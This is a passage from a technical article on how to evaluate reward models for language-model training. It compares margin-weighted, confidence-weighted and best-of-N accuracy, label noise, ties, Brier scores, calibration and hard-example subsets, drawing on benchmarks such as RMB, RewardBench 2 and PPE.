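Ratings may also mean different things for different prompts. A factual mistake might lower an answer's rating by three points, while a good poem might be rated only one point above a dull one because annotators avoid extreme ratings for poetry. Each factual pair would then have three times the weight of a poetry pair. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing each margin by the average margin of its category, which makes each category's total weight proportional to its number of pairs. Dividing by the average margin of each prompt makes sense only if there are several pairs per prompt, because with one pair per prompt every weight becomes 1 and the result is plain accuracy.

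The third source is a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge, such as the GPT-4 ratings that Qin and colleagues used as training margins. This costs little and gives finely graded margins, but they depend on the scoring model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored the chosen and rejected answers in public preference datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama, and repeated this for two datasets with a second reward model, Skywork. The two sets of margins had similarly shaped distributions, but Skywork's were more spread out, with larger positive margins and more negative outliers.

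A negative margin means that the scoring model gave the rejected answer a higher score than the chosen one. Margin-weighted accuracy does not allow negative weights, so the evaluator has to decide whether to drop such pairs, give them zero weight or reverse their labels. If the labels are reversed, the scoring model alone determines which answer counts as better.

A single pair with a very large margin can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the test of models A and B included a 101st pair, with a margin of 20, that model A gets wrong and model B gets right. Model A's margin-weighted accuracy would fall from 87.3% to 64.0%, and model B's would rise from 62.7% to 72.7%. The effective sample size would be only about 12.

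Capping the margins limits this effect, as does raising them to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives plain accuracy and 1 the full weighting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, used a power in training, multiplying the loss for each pair by a power of the difference between two reward-model scores. They tried exponents of 0.5 and 1. On dialogue data, both improved the policies according to the two reward models used for evaluation, and neither exponent was consistently better. With an exponent of 0.5, the extra pair would no longer reverse the order of models A and B, which would score 77.5% and 69.3%, but the result would no longer be the share of quality lost.

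Wang, Zhang and colleagues also criticize margins from ordinary reward models because these models score each answer separately. They trained a different model that takes both answers as input and predicts the margin directly. Its training loss penalizes predicting a nonzero margin for two identical answers, or a margin that doesn't change sign when the answers are swapped.

Bias in the scoring model is harder to remove than outliers. If the model is biased towards long answers, it will assign large margins to pairs in which the chosen answer is much longer, and reward models with the same bias will look better than they are. Labels can cause a similar problem. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from the Skywork series on the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, where some labels come from people and others from GPT-4. The two models were within 2.2 points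 of each other on the human-labelled subsets, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the GPT-4-labelled ones. They suggest that the Skywork model's training data contained GPT-4 judgements. Using a scoring model from a different family than the models under test reduces the risk of shared bias, as does checking a sample of its margins against human ratings.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that if people only compare answers, it is unclear whether a meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the order of the answers. On that view, margin-weighted accuracy relies on reward differences that the data may not contain. The objection is weaker when annotators have rated the strength of their preferences, but it still applies to the exact numbers assigned to those ratings.

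### Weighting by the model's own score gap

Weighting each pair by the score gap of the reward model under test, which is always available, would measure whether the model's errors are confident or narrow, not how much quality they lose. Suppose that model B from the example produces a score gap of 5 on each of the 75 pairs that it orders correctly and of −0.1 on each of its 25 errors. Weighted by its own gaps, its accuracy would be 375/377.5, or 99.3%. It would still lose 37% of the quality at stake, because 20 of the 25 errors fall on pairs with large preference margins.

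Such weights also differ between reward models, so two models tested on the same pairs are effectively scored on different mixes of them. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* compares explicit margins, which come from an external reward model, with implicit margins, which come from the policy being trained, as measures of preference data quality. The two measures often give contradictory results on the same data.

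The size of the gap on wrong pairs is still useful as a separate measure. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports it as error severity. On RewardBench, a reward model trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss made 433 errors with an average gap of 3.827, and one trained with ordinal regression made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.501. Part of the difference in average gap may come from scale, because a model whose scores all lie close together will also have small gaps on its errors. Dividing each model's gaps by their average size over all pairs would make the comparison fairer.

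Malik and colleagues use the tested model's score gaps in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, where a prompt has several correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether all the correct answers rank above all the incorrect ones. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Malik and colleagues call the combination a "weighted score", but it doesn't use preference margins.

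### Other measures called weighted accuracy

Elsewhere, "weighted accuracy" often means an average over classes. Bouras, Durand and Khoury (2025), in *Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation*, trained a model to predict which of two headlines would attract more clicks. They used 3,305 Facebook posts by *Le Soleil*, a French-language Canadian newspaper, and sorted them into seven ranks by number of clicks. The ranks were very unequal in size, with 1,660 headlines between 100 and 1,000 clicks and only four at 100,000 or more.

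They paired headlines from different ranks and calculated plain accuracy in the usual way. For weighted accuracy, they took all the pairs that contain at least one headline of a given rank, calculated the accuracy on those pairs, and averaged the results over the ranks:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} a_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of ranks and $a_k$ the accuracy on pairs that contain a headline of rank $k$. A pair thus counts more if one of its headlines belongs to a rare rank, however close the two headlines are in clicks. Margin weighting would instead give more weight to pairs whose headlines differ greatly in clicks.

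Using weighted instead of plain accuracy made little difference in this case. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, plain accuracy averaged 84.48% and weighted accuracy 84.86% for the French headlines. For the English translations, the averages were 85.13% and 85.19%. Bouras and colleagues chose weighted accuracy so that the common ranks would not dominate the result. RewardBench averages over its sections for the same reason.

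Other weights reflect how certain the label is, as in the confidence-weighted accuracy of *RMB* (2024), or how much harm an error does in policy training, as in the harm-aware accuracy of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). Because "weighted accuracy" is ambiguous, any report of it should include the formula and the source of the weights.

### Use in practice

Margin-weighted accuracy is very rare in work on reward models, and no established benchmark appears to report it. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, tested 24 model configurations on three measures that don't use preference margins: pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and the consistency of rankings when a prompt is paraphrased. *RightDiff* (2026) reports unweighted accuracy for each subset of RewardBench and each domain of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests sensitivity to small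 errors and to style.

One likely reason is that many test sets contain no margins. RewardBench 2, for example, mostly contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones. If every correct answer counts as 1 and every incorrect one as 0, all margins are equal and weighting doesn't change the score. Weighting matters only when quality varies by degree, as with helpfulness or writing style.

Margins are much more common as weights in training than in evaluation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength, which has roughly the same effect as showing the model the stronger pairs two or three times. Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench with this loss, compared with 91.5 for both the ordinary loss and a version of Meta's margin loss. The RewardBench score did not take preference strength into account.

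*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses two example pairs to explain why such weights can help. In the first, the rewards differ widely, and the model in training has about a 50% probability of ordering the pair correctly. The second is a near-tie, which the model has only an 8% probability of ordering correctly. The ordinary loss corrects the model in proportion to its probability of being wrong, so the near-tie produces almost twice as strong a correction (92% against 50%), even though its rewards barely differ. Multiplying each correction by the pair's reward difference gives the first pair more influence.

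A few researchers test for strength of preference in another way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* measures how often a reward model predicts the annotators' preference rating on a scale from −3 to +3. On 448 held-out pairs, the model trained with ordinal regression predicted the exact rating in 29.7% of cases and came within one step in 72.5%. Three models trained with other losses, with thresholds added after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. When a dataset includes such ratings, evaluators could report margin-weighted accuracy alongside plain accuracy without further annotation.

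## How should ties and uncertain labels count?

A preference pair may deserve little weight because its two answers are almost equally good, or because its label may be wrong. Margin weights address only the first case. In the second, a model that picks the better answer is marked wrong if the label is incorrect.

Near-ties and uncertain labels often occur together, since annotators disagree more about close pairs, but either can occur without the other. When one of two long proofs has a fatal mistake in the middle, the difference in quality is large, yet annotators who can't follow the argument will often choose the wrong proof. If two answers are identical except for a typo, every annotator will choose the clean one, although the difference hardly matters. An evaluator can safely give the typo pair a low weight, but the proof pair needs a better label.

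### Random label errors

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward. Let $e$ be the flip rate, the probability that a label names the wrong answer. If label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the model matches the label when both are right, with probability $a(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, with probability $(1-a)e$. On average,

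$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

| True accuracy | Measured, e = 0.10 | Measured, e = 0.25 | Measured, e = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more useful form:

$$\text{measured accuracy} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\,\big(a - \tfrac12\big).$$

Random flips therefore shrink every model's distance from 50% by the same factor. As long as $e$ is below one half, the expected order of the models stays the same, and a model that is truly above 50% still scores above 50%, apart from chance variation in a small test set. But flips make models harder to tell apart. With a flip rate of 25%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 5, and an evaluator needs about four times as many pairs to detect it.

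A score clearly below 50% thus points to a systematic error rather than random noise. *RMB*, a benchmark whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings of the answers, reports that some models score below chance in its sex-related safety scenarios. Either those models systematically favour the worse answers or the labels there are systematically wrong.

The flip rate is hard to estimate, because the people who check the labels also make mistakes. Three annotators judged a sample of pairs from *RMB* and agreed with the labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs. They agreed with one another only 70% of the time, so fewer than 25% of the labels may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% on the helpfulness pairs, which shows that a reward model can score well above 75%.

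The same reasoning can separate the annotators' errors from errors in the labels. If each annotator errs independently at a rate $h$, two of them agree with probability $(1-h)^2 + h^2$, so 70% agreement implies that $h$ is about 18%. Such annotators would match the labels 75.4% of the time if only about 10% of the labels were wrong. If the 75.4% refers to the majority vote of the three annotators, which errs less often, the estimated share of wrong labels rises to 19%. Given these two estimates, a perfect reward model would score between 81% and 90%.

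A second check gives a similar figure. On a separate set of helpfulness pairs where all three annotators agreed, the labels matched the annotators' choice 84.7% of the time, so about 15% of these labels were probably wrong.

### When label errors are not random

The formula fails if the reward model and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose 25 of 100 labels are wrong because the annotators preferred the longer answer. A reward model with the same bias could match all 100 labels, so its measured accuracy would be 100% although its true accuracy is 75%. A perfect reward model would have a measured accuracy of only 75%.

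The flip rate can also vary from pair to pair. Suppose that half the pairs in a test are clear and have a flip rate of 5%, while the other half are close and have a flip rate of 40%. Two models have the same true accuracy:

| | True accuracy, clear pairs | True accuracy, close pairs | True accuracy, all pairs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 80% | 71.8% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 66.5% |

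Model A's measured accuracy is 5 points higher because it does better on the pairs with reliable labels. In expectation, a pair with flip rate $e$ influences the comparison in proportion to $1-2e$, which is 0.9 for the clear pairs and 0.2 for the close ones. Plain accuracy therefore already gives doubtful pairs less influence, even though it counts every label equally.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy in RMB

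*RMB* tried to reduce the effect of label noise by estimating how certain each label is. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, two large language models, each compared the answers in every pair ten times. The paper defines the confidence $c$ of a pair as the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular answer. A reward model gets a credit of $c$ if it agrees with the benchmark's label and $1-c$ if it disagrees. With $g_i = 1$ for agreement and 0 for disagreement,

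$$\text{confidence-weighted accuracy} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[c_i\,g_i + (1-c_i)(1-g_i)\big].$$

The highest possible score is the average confidence, so even a perfect ranker can't reach 100% unless every vote is unanimous. For three pairs with confidences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, a model that agrees with all the labels gets (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or 80%, and one that disagrees with all of them gets 20%.

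The credit for a pair equals $(1-c) + (2c-1)g$. The first term is the same for every reward model, so only the second can affect the ranking. Confidence-weighted accuracy therefore ranks models in the same order as ordinary weighted accuracy with weights of $2c-1$. A pair with a 10:10 vote gets no weight, a 15:5 vote gets half weight, and a unanimous vote gets full weight.

If $c$ is the probability that the label is right, the confidence weight $2c-1$ equals $1-2e$. Noisy labels already reduce a pair's influence by this factor, so the weight applies it a second time. This makes the result less noisy but gives even more influence to pairs with clear labels. To recover the true accuracy over all pairs, an evaluator would have to divide by $1-2e$ instead, which would magnify the chance errors on the doubtful pairs.

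The appendix gives plain and confidence-weighted scores for 16 models on the 10,067 helpfulness pairs. These are nine of them:

| Model | Plain accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy | Rank, plain | Rank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 87.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 81.8% | 84.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 81.7% | 85.8% | 3 | 3 (tied) |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 86.0% | 4 | 2 |
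| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.1% | 85.8% | 5 | 3 (tied) |
| Qwen2-72B | 81.0% | 85.7% | 6 | 5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 80.9% | 7 | 10 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 81.4% | 10 | 9 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13b | 56.2% | 58.0% | 16 | 16 |

The order changed only among models with similar scores. Eurus fell four places, but less than one percentage point had separated it from the model in sixth place. The best model and the bottom six kept their positions.

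Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B, the two models that cast the votes, gained the most, at 4.7 points each. The eight general language models used as judges gained 4.0 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the eight trained reward models. This suggests that the votes favour models that judge similarly to the voters.

The rise in all 16 scores is surprising. Compared with plain accuracy, the formula subtracts $1-c$ for each pair on which a model agrees with the label and adds $1-c$ for each pair on which it disagrees. A score can rise only if the disagreements account for more than half of the sum of $1-c$ over all pairs. Under the stated definition of $c$, all 16 models would have had to do worse than chance on the pairs with split votes, which random label errors can't explain. Perhaps $c$ was actually the share of votes for the benchmark's own label. It could then fall below one half, and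 in those cases a reward model would get more credit for agreeing with most voters than for agreeing with the label.

*RMB* tested whether the weighting made benchmark scores correlate better with best-of-N results, and found no improvement. The test was unlikely to find any, because it covered only trained reward models, and the weighting barely changes how the eight in the appendix rank on preference pairs. The only changes are that ArmoRM moves from second to fifth place and there is one new tie.

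The researchers suspect that the weighting makes the test easier because it favours pairs that 70-billion-parameter models can already distinguish. Consistent with this, confidence tended to be lower when GPT-4 had given the two answers similar ratings, so the weights partly track the preference margin. The weights are also only a rough guide to human certainty. Annotators agreed 66% of the time on pairs with a confidence below 0.7, and still only 79% on pairs above 0.9. Asking the same model ten times measures how consistent its answers are, but it can give the same wrong answer each time.

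### Several correct answers

Some pairs have no better answer. "Red" and "green" are equally good replies to "Name a color of the rainbow", so any label would be arbitrary and every model's expected accuracy would be 50%. The usual solution is to leave such pairs out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and calculates accuracy only on the comparisons that did not end in a tie. But a test without ties would not detect a reward model that scores "red" far above "green".

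The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests for this. Its 102 prompts each have several correct answers and several incorrect ones, which Malik and colleagues wrote by hand with help from language models. A reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers.

The gap is taken here as the lowest correct score minus the highest incorrect score, and the spread as the highest correct score minus the lowest. In this invented example, three reward models score five answers to the rainbow question:

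| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Green (correct) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Violet (correct) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Pink (incorrect) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gap between correct and incorrect | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Spread among correct | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| First condition | met | met | not met |
| Second condition | met | not met | not met |

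Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six preference pairs. Models A and B order all six correctly, so plain accuracy can't distinguish them. Model C orders five of the six correctly but fails the first condition, because ranking even one incorrect answer above a correct one violates it.

Model B's scores would be a problem in RLHF. Switching from "pink" to "violet" would raise a policy's reward by only 0.3, while switching from "violet" to "red" would raise it by 2.8. Training would therefore put more pressure on the policy to repeat one correct answer than to avoid incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues designed the second condition to detect this problem. The problem matters less for best-of-N, which returns a correct answer whether "red" or "violet" has the top score.

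The paper does not state how much each condition counts toward the Ties score. Some reward models with high overall scores do comparatively poorly on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the benchmark with an average of 84.1 but scores 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averages 80.5 and scores 90.6 on Ties. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

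Training data can have a large effect on the Ties score. Malik and colleagues used two collections of preference pairs to train reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The best model trained on one collection scored 62.4 on Ties, the best trained on the other scored 56.0, and the best trained on both scored 87.6. Their averages over all six subsets differed much less, at 63.7, 64.5 and 73.3.

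Ties can also occur in the scores. Language-model judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. Plain accuracy counts equal scores as errors because it requires the chosen answer to score strictly higher. In the subsets with one correct answer out of four, Malik and colleagues instead give such judges half a point for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which is what breaking the tie at random would yield on average. For example, a judge that orders 60% of preference pairs correctly and rates the answers equally in another 30% has an accuracy of 60% if ties count as errors and 75% if they earn half a point.

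### The Brier score

The Ties subset compares score gaps within one prompt. An evaluator can also check whether each gap has a sensible size, because the Bradley-Terry model converts it into a probability. If $p = \sigma(\text{score gap})$ is the predicted probability that annotators prefer the chosen answer, the Brier score is the average squared difference between this prediction and the outcome $y$, where lower is better:

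$$\text{Brier score} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

With a single label per pair, $y$ is 1 because annotators preferred the chosen answer. A score gap of +1.7 gives a probability of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.02. The penalty is 0.28 for a narrow error with a gap of −0.1, and 0.64 for a confident error with a gap of −1.4. A model that gives every answer the same score gets a penalty of 0.25.

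The Brier score needs no separate confidence weights to handle uncertain labels. Suppose that a share $q$ of annotators would prefer the first of two answers, and the test uses the judgement of one annotator at random. The expected penalty is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is the same for every reward model, so the best prediction is $p = q$. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer, a score gap of 0.4 predicts about 60% and has an expected penalty of 0.24. A gap of 3 predicts 95% and has an expected penalty of 0.36, although both gaps give the same accuracy. When annotators are evenly divided, the best gap is zero, so ties can stay in the test with $y = 0.5$.

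*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who preferred each answer as the outcome, instead of a single majority label. It aims to reproduce disagreement among annotators rather than treat it as noise, and it measures how closely the combined predictions of several reward models match the observed shares. For a single reward model that only picks one answer, it reports regret, the extra error compared with always choosing the majority's answer. On a pair with a 60:40 split, choosing the minority's answer disagrees with 60% of annotators instead of 40%, so the regret is 20 percentage points. This equals $2c-1$, the weight implied by *RMB*'s formula, at $c = 0.6$.

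### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains this with weather forecasts. It should rain on 30% of the days with a predicted 30% chance of rain. Likewise, annotators should prefer the first answer in 80% of the pairs where a reward model gives it an 80% chance of winning.

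The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70 to 80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) enters each pair twice, once with the chosen answer first and once with the rejected answer first. Without the reversed pairs, the first answer would win every comparison, and even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated.

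Suppose a reward model produces score gaps of 3 points in either direction and orders 75% of pairs correctly. The gaps imply it should be right 95% of the time, so its calibration error is 20 percentage points. Dividing all its scores by 2.7 would reduce the implied probability to 75% and remove the error. The Brier score would improve from 0.23 to 0.19, but the accuracy and the result on the Ties subset, which compares one gap with another, would not change.

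A reward model can have a low calibration error without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average outcome has no calibration error. A reward model could do this by giving every answer the same score, but the problem would show in its Brier score of 0.25.

In practice, more accurate reward models also tend to be better calibrated. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two on a reward model benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for three models on RewardBench:

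| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM-32B | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM-RgFT-32B | 90.9% | 5.2% |

OPRM is the paper's own method, and three models are too few to establish a general relationship. The paper also groups scores into "bad", "normal" and "good" before calculating the calibration error, so the figures do not directly measure the probabilities implied by score gaps.

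*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses the Brier score to detect overconfidence, but calculates it on a ranking of 20 language models rather than on individual pairs. When both acted as judges with the same prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a better Brier score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.04 against 0.06) but lower pairwise accuracy (65.7% against 67.3%).

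## What makes an example hard?

Weighted accuracy keeps every pair in the test, while hard-example accuracy is plain accuracy on a smaller set of pairs that the evaluator selected or built to be difficult. The score means little unless readers know the rule that decides which pairs belong to the set. Benchmarks use different rules, and a reward model can do well under one and badly under another.

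| Source of difficulty | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small preference margin | *RMB* keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by less than 2.5 | Fine distinctions in quality |
| Attractive wrong answer | The LLMBar pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section | Whether the score depends on what the prompt asked for |
| Hard prompt | The hard prompts in Preference Proxy Evaluations | Judgement of answers to demanding requests |
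| Similar answers | The similar-response pairs in the same benchmark | Sensitivity to small differences |
| Failure of earlier models | A filter on how often a language model answers a question correctly | Cases that models have not yet mastered |
| More rejected answers | RewardBench 2, with three per prompt | Picking the best answer from a group |

### Small preference margins

*RMB* had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and formed pairs from answers to the same prompt with different ratings. It then dropped every pair whose ratings differed by 2.5 or more. The largest possible difference is 4, so this mild filter removes the clearest pairs but leaves many in which one answer is rated two points higher. *RMB* also balanced the number of pairs across rating gaps, which stops near-ties from dominating the set.

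RewardBench applies a similar rule to MT Bench, a set of conversations with ratings from 1 to 10. The easy subset pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and the hard subset pairs answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6.

A stricter threshold makes the test harder in two ways. The reward model has to detect smaller differences, and more of the labels are wrong because raters are less reliable on close pairs. A low score on such a set therefore needs to be compared with the score that careful human judges get on the same pairs.

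### Attractive wrong answers

An answer can also be clearly worse and still look good. Most pairs in Chat Hard, one of the four core sections of RewardBench, include such an answer. Lambert and colleagues took 419 of the section's 456 pairs from LLMBar, a 2023 test set for language models that act as judges. Of those, 319 are deliberately misleading, often because the rejected answer responds to a slightly different prompt. For example, if a user asks for three ways to clean with baking soda, the rejected answer might be a well-written list of three ways to bake with it.

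The largest of these subsets, Neighbor, has 134 pairs built from similar prompts. GPTInst has 92 pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt. LLMBar Natural contains 100 ordinary comparisons without a trap. These are some of the scores from 2024, in per cent:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | MT Bench Hard | LLMBar Natural | LLMBar Neighbor | LLMBar GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
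| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 95.8 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 91.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 95.8 | 49.6 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 |

Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2% on Chat Hard, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but its accuracy was 91.9% on the pairs with close ratings and only 31.3% on the 134 Neighbor pairs. Random guessing would almost never score that low on so many pairs, so the model must have systematically given higher scores to the answer to the wrong question. Its accuracy on the close-rated pairs shows that it could compare quality, but it gave too little weight to relevance.

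Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 13 points higher on Chat Hard than on the supposedly easier Chat section, so difficulty depends partly on the model. Chat Hard was hard for reward models that favoured polished answers, but less so for this one, which had other weaknesses.

### Hard prompts

A difficult prompt does not necessarily make a difficult pair. Choosing between two answers to a request for a complex database query is easy if one of them breaks off after a line, while choosing between two charming birthday greetings is hard.

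*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that can be used to check this. It has 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users and reports accuracy separately for several subsets, including 5,195 hard prompts. The table shows four of the 13 trained reward models, the average of all 13, and a baseline that judges answers by their length.

| Reward model | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Similar answers | Shorter answer won |
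|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.4% | 66.9% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 63.9% | 61.4% | 64.1% | 39.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 63.2% | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.1% | 59.6% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of 13 reward models | 61.1% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 50.5% |
| Length baseline | 59.7% | 59.2% | 61.3% | 6.1% |

On average, the reward models did slightly better on the hard prompts than on the easy ones. Seven of the 13 scored higher on hard prompts and six on easy ones. The Skywork model scored 2.1 points lower on the hard prompts, while Starling-RM-34B scored 2.5 points higher.

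One possible reason is that the labels are users' votes. A user who can't check a difficult proof may vote for the answer with the clearer layout, and a reward model can predict that vote without being able to check the proof either.

The difficulty of the prompt matters more when the label depends on whether the answer is correct. In a second part of PPE, a language model answers each question 32 times, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and the reward model compares right answers with wrong ones. The nine trained reward models with published results on this test scored 53 to 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 63 to 79% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPQA is multiple-choice, though, so some of the answers marked right may be lucky guesses with bad reasoning.

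### Similar answers

Similarity between the two answers had almost no effect on accuracy for the Chatbot Arena pairs. The 13 reward models averaged 60.5% on pairs with similar answers and 61.0% on all pairs. Two answers can share most of their content and still differ in a way that is easy to judge.

Similar answers are a stricter test when one small difference decides which answer is right. In RewardBench's code pairs, for example, a bug may change only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues found scores between 35% and 97% on the Reasoning section, which is mostly code.

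In the PPE table, accuracy drops most on pairs in which users preferred the shorter answer. Average accuracy there is close to chance, and Starling-RM-34B falls to 39.2%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does best on this subset, although it ranks only ninth of the 13 models on all pairs. Selecting pairs by which answer won isolates the cases in which a preference for length leads to errors, but it also raises the scores of models that prefer shorter answers. RM-Bench tests for misleading style more systematically.

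### Several rejected answers

A benchmark can also become harder without any change in the quality of the answers. If a prompt comes with one chosen and several rejected answers, the evaluator can require the reward model to score the chosen answer above all the others. *RMB* calls the share of prompts on which this succeeds best-of-N accuracy. For $M$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $k_i$ rejected answers,

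$$\text{best-of-N accuracy} = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i}\mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,ij})\,\big].$$

The product is 1 only if every comparison is correct. One error makes it 0, whether the chosen answer comes second or last.

With three rejected answers, as in RewardBench 2, chance is 25%. With $k$ rejected answers it is $1/(k+1)$.

The three comparisons for a prompt share the same chosen answer, so its score affects all three and successes tend to occur together. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly would get all three right 51% of the time (0.8³). Because they share an answer, the actual rate tends to be higher. With random scores, for example, all three are right 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% (0.5³) that independent comparisons would give.

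A more realistic calculation assumes that the errors in the four scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the three rejected answers are equally good. The last column of the table below shows the limits without these assumptions. If $p$ is the pairwise accuracy over all comparisons, best-of-N accuracy with three rejected answers can't exceed $p$, because every failed prompt has at most three wrong comparisons. It also can't be lower than $3p - 2$, because every failed prompt has at least one.

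| Pairwise accuracy | Independent comparisons | Independent errors in the scores | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 70% | 34% | 47% | 10–70% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 40–80% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 70–90% |

The wide range means that best-of-N accuracy provides information that pairwise accuracy doesn't. If two models both order 80% of pairs correctly, a model whose errors are concentrated on a few prompts is much better at finding the best answer than one that makes a single error on each of many prompts.

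In *RMB*, scores fell by an average of 17.5 percentage points from the pairwise test to the best-of-N test. The best-of-N lists contain at least two rejected answers but vary in length, so the chance level varies too instead of staying at 25%. The drop was larger for language models acting as judges than for trained reward models, especially on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of 19 models on the harmlessness pairs with 76.4%, but twelfth on the best-of-N lists with 51.8%.

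The best-of-N scores are also further apart. On helpfulness, the best and worst models differed by 28 points on pairs and 42 points on lists. The wider gap makes models easier to rank if there are enough lists, but a longer list also has more chances for a single bad label to turn a correct choice into an error.

### The construction of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 uses new data and more rejected answers. Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that developers had not used to test language models. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that users agreed to share. The team sorted candidate prompts by quality and topic, checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks, and cut an initial set of about 3,000 to 1,865. The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers.

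The table covers every domain except Ties. Its last column shows the scores of the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | How the team checked the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them made on instruction | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then a manual check | 66.3% |
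| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Majority vote of answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They handle a risky request wrongly | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They respond to a slightly altered prompt | A manual check of the method, not of every answer | 98.4% |

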